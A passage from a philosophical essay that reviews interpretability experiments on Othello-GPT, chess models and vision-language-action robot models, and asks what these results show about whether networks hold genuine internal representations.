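### Othello and chess from lists of moves

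Kenneth Li and colleagues carried out the best-known experiment of this kind in 2022, using Othello, a game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. Their network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move in millions of computer-generated games. It received only lists of moves such as F5 and D6, with no rules and no picture of a board. It almost always predicted legal moves, even when the researchers left every game that began with one of the four possible first moves out of the training data, so it could not just have memorised games.

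The probes identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network. In their discussion of these results in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out that Othello-GPT might still not have used the information the probes found. Li and colleagues tested whether it did by changing the network's activity, in 1,000 cases, as if one disc had a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong moves was 2.68 without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could never have met in training.

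These results meet all of Harding's criteria. Altering the network's activity makes that activity misrepresent the game, and the false board predicts which illegal moves the network will output. Since changing one disc in the internal state affects moves elsewhere on the board, the state also looks more like a stand-in than a relay.

One weakness was that Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe to recover the board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a simple linear probe could recover the same information if they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

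Adam Karvonen extended the work to chess in 2024 with a network trained to predict the next character in records of human games. Probes could read the board from the network's activity, and altering that activity changed its moves to match the altered board. The network also had an internal state that tracked the players' skill, which a picture of the board would not show. Increasing that state raised the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

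Two follow-ups from 2025 support different conclusions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that all of them acquired similar information about the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues further trained such networks to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones. This suggests that a network may keep only as much of the position as it needs to predict the next move. The result seriously qualifies the claim that the network has a model of the board, if "model" means a complete picture. Teleosemantics would lead us to expect this result, because training did not reward the network for distinguishing boards that allow the same moves.

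None of these networks had a camera, and the random Othello games didn't involve any real discs, so the networks' states could at most be about positions in a game. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, citing research on networks' internal states, that predicting text can, in limited domains, select for states that track something beyond the text. Even if they are right, a state that tracks a game position doesn't thereby refer to a piece of wood.

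### Inside robots with cameras

*Vision-language-action models*, which include the π-series, take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and output arm movements. They come closer to the reward-trained robot, although most learn from recorded demonstrations.

Several studies have probed OpenVLA, a widely used model of this kind. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on all 33 of its hidden layers while it moved bowls in a simulator. The probes identified relations such as "the bowl is on the plate" with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Such accuracy can be easy to reach, because they kept every relation that held in between 1% and 99% of the pictures. For a relation that held in 5% of them, a probe that always output "no" would have been 95% accurate. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues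 (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, report that probes could also recover how the scene changes from one moment to the next, outperforming a baseline.

Neither result shows that the arm depends on this information, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes that distinguished types of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions. Yet when they told one of these models, π0.5, *not* to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

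Researchers test what information the arm uses by copying activity from one run of the model into another, a method called *activation patching*. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that each layer and position needs a separate run, so a thorough search takes a lot of compute. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports more than 775,000 such interventions on three models. In one scene, an apple lay on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction was to pick up the apple. The researchers copied in activity from runs with a different instruction, a different layout, or both. The arm's next move should depend on what the copied activity represents.

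| The other run had | If the activity stands for the requested object | If it stands for the layout | If it stands for the place to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana", with the fruits exchanged | Arm switches sides | Arm switches sides | No change |
| "Banana", same layout | Arm switches sides | No change | Arm switches sides |
| "Apple", with the fruits exchanged | No change | Arm switches sides | Arm switches sides |

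The researchers measured how far the arm's planned path shifted towards the other fruit, where 0 is no shift and 1 is a complete switch. They first copied, from one run into another, the activity that passes from the part of the model that handles pictures and words to the part that generates movement. When both the instruction and the layout differed between the runs, the shift was never more than 0.022. When only one differed, copying at a single connection in the model MolmoBot produced a shift of more than 0.5. This is the pattern expected if the copied activity represents a place to reach.

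In earlier layers, copying the activity at the word "banana" changed which fruit the arm reached for, and copying the image activity changed where the model located the requested fruit. In later layers, the activity at the instruction's words encoded the location to reach for, even when the words were identical in both runs. The models seem to combine the identity of the requested object with the locations of the objects to determine where to reach.

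A further test supports this account. The researchers trained a version of MolmoBot that kept only three of its 36 connections, around the layer where copying had the most effect. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. After equal amounts of extra training, versions with a single connection succeeded 44.5% of the time if it came from that region and 17.8% if it came from a layer well outside it.

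This is good evidence that states for objects and their positions guide the arm. It is weaker evidence for stand-ins, because the experiments tested only 13 pairs of objects in two positions, at the first moment of each task, with everything in view. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* also acknowledges that the late activity may be a plan for a movement rather than a record of a location.

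### An arm that reaches for the old place

Grant and colleagues are more sceptical. They conclude from an experiment with a real arm that π0.5 has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates and not a concept of the task. They recorded the model's activity while the arm carried out one task, then replayed it in the layers that generate movement while the arm was supposed to do another. The arm did the recorded task in all 26 trials, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. Random activity of the same strength had this effect in one of 48 trials. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old place, where it closed on air or on whatever block was there.

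The replay doesn't establish that much. The recorded activity came from pictures of the object in its old place, and it overwrote the fresh activity at every step, so a network that used an inner model would also have sent the arm to the wrong place. Without the replay, the arm went to the object's new position. The experiment does show that the late activity specifies a place or a movement and doesn't follow the object by itself, which agrees with the patching results. Stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from the tests it cites, in which slightly moving the objects reduced the success rate of two well-known models to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. Such robots may track objects only near the places where the objects appeared in training.

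Researchers can also push the activity gradually in one direction. Grant and colleagues report that early work of this kind, described in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), changed how fast an arm moved and how high it lifted things. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the positions of two mugs in a simulator. Their probes could read where the mugs were, but pushing the activity along the direction that the probe read often had little effect on the arm, or the opposite of the intended effect. Once they took into account how the rest of the model turned that activity into movement, pushing worked in 138 of 140 cases. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 9 cm from the white mug if they had pushed towards it, 11.8 cm if they had not pushed, and 20 cm if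 they had pushed away from it.

Jeong and colleagues also gave their probe a possible arm movement, and the probe could predict from the model's activity where the mugs would end up. This comes close to Ramsey's idea of a stand-in, which a system can use to try out an action before taking it. But the probe made the prediction, and nothing in the experiment indicates that the model itself compares possible movements the way Stockfish compares moves.

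### Which theories the results can test

Two warnings from 2026 apply to all this work. The first, made earlier, is that similar activity in different networks is weak evidence that they represent the same thing. Landau and Keren report that when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance resemblance, many of the similarities others had found between AI models disappeared, though some of the more local ones remained. The resemblance between Yuan and Søgaard's seven networks is therefore weaker evidence than the effects of altering Othello-GPT.

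Researchers also use the word "representation" for different things. Baker and colleagues distinguish a state that carries information, a state whose information is useful or in a usable form, and a state that the system actually uses. In machine learning the word often means only the first. When a paper reports that a robot's network represents a mug, the claim may be only that the network's state carries information about the mug, as a person's heart rate carries information about her excitement.

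Subject to those warnings, the experiments can count against the claim that a trained network only relays signals from camera to arm. Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample for networks that play games from lists of moves, and the robot models are a partial one. Engineers could also use such methods to run Fodor's test for asymmetric dependence on a real network. The methods could help apply Dretske's later theory by identifying which state controls the gripper, but engineers would need the training record to establish that the state gained control because it indicated knights.

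Dennett's view is harder to test in this way, because he attributes beliefs to the whole robot based on what it does. If the arm kept reaching for an empty square, that would count against saying the robot believes a knight has moved, whatever was happening inside the network.

The duplicate robot would again give the same results as the trained one, so these experiments cannot show whether history matters. They also cannot show whether the robot is conscious or cares about the game. Hutto and Myin can accept that altering the activity changes the moves and still deny that the activity has content, and Schweizer can call "the network has a false board" a convenient description. But they would still need that description, or one very like it, to predict that the robot will try to put its rook on a square where a knight is standing.
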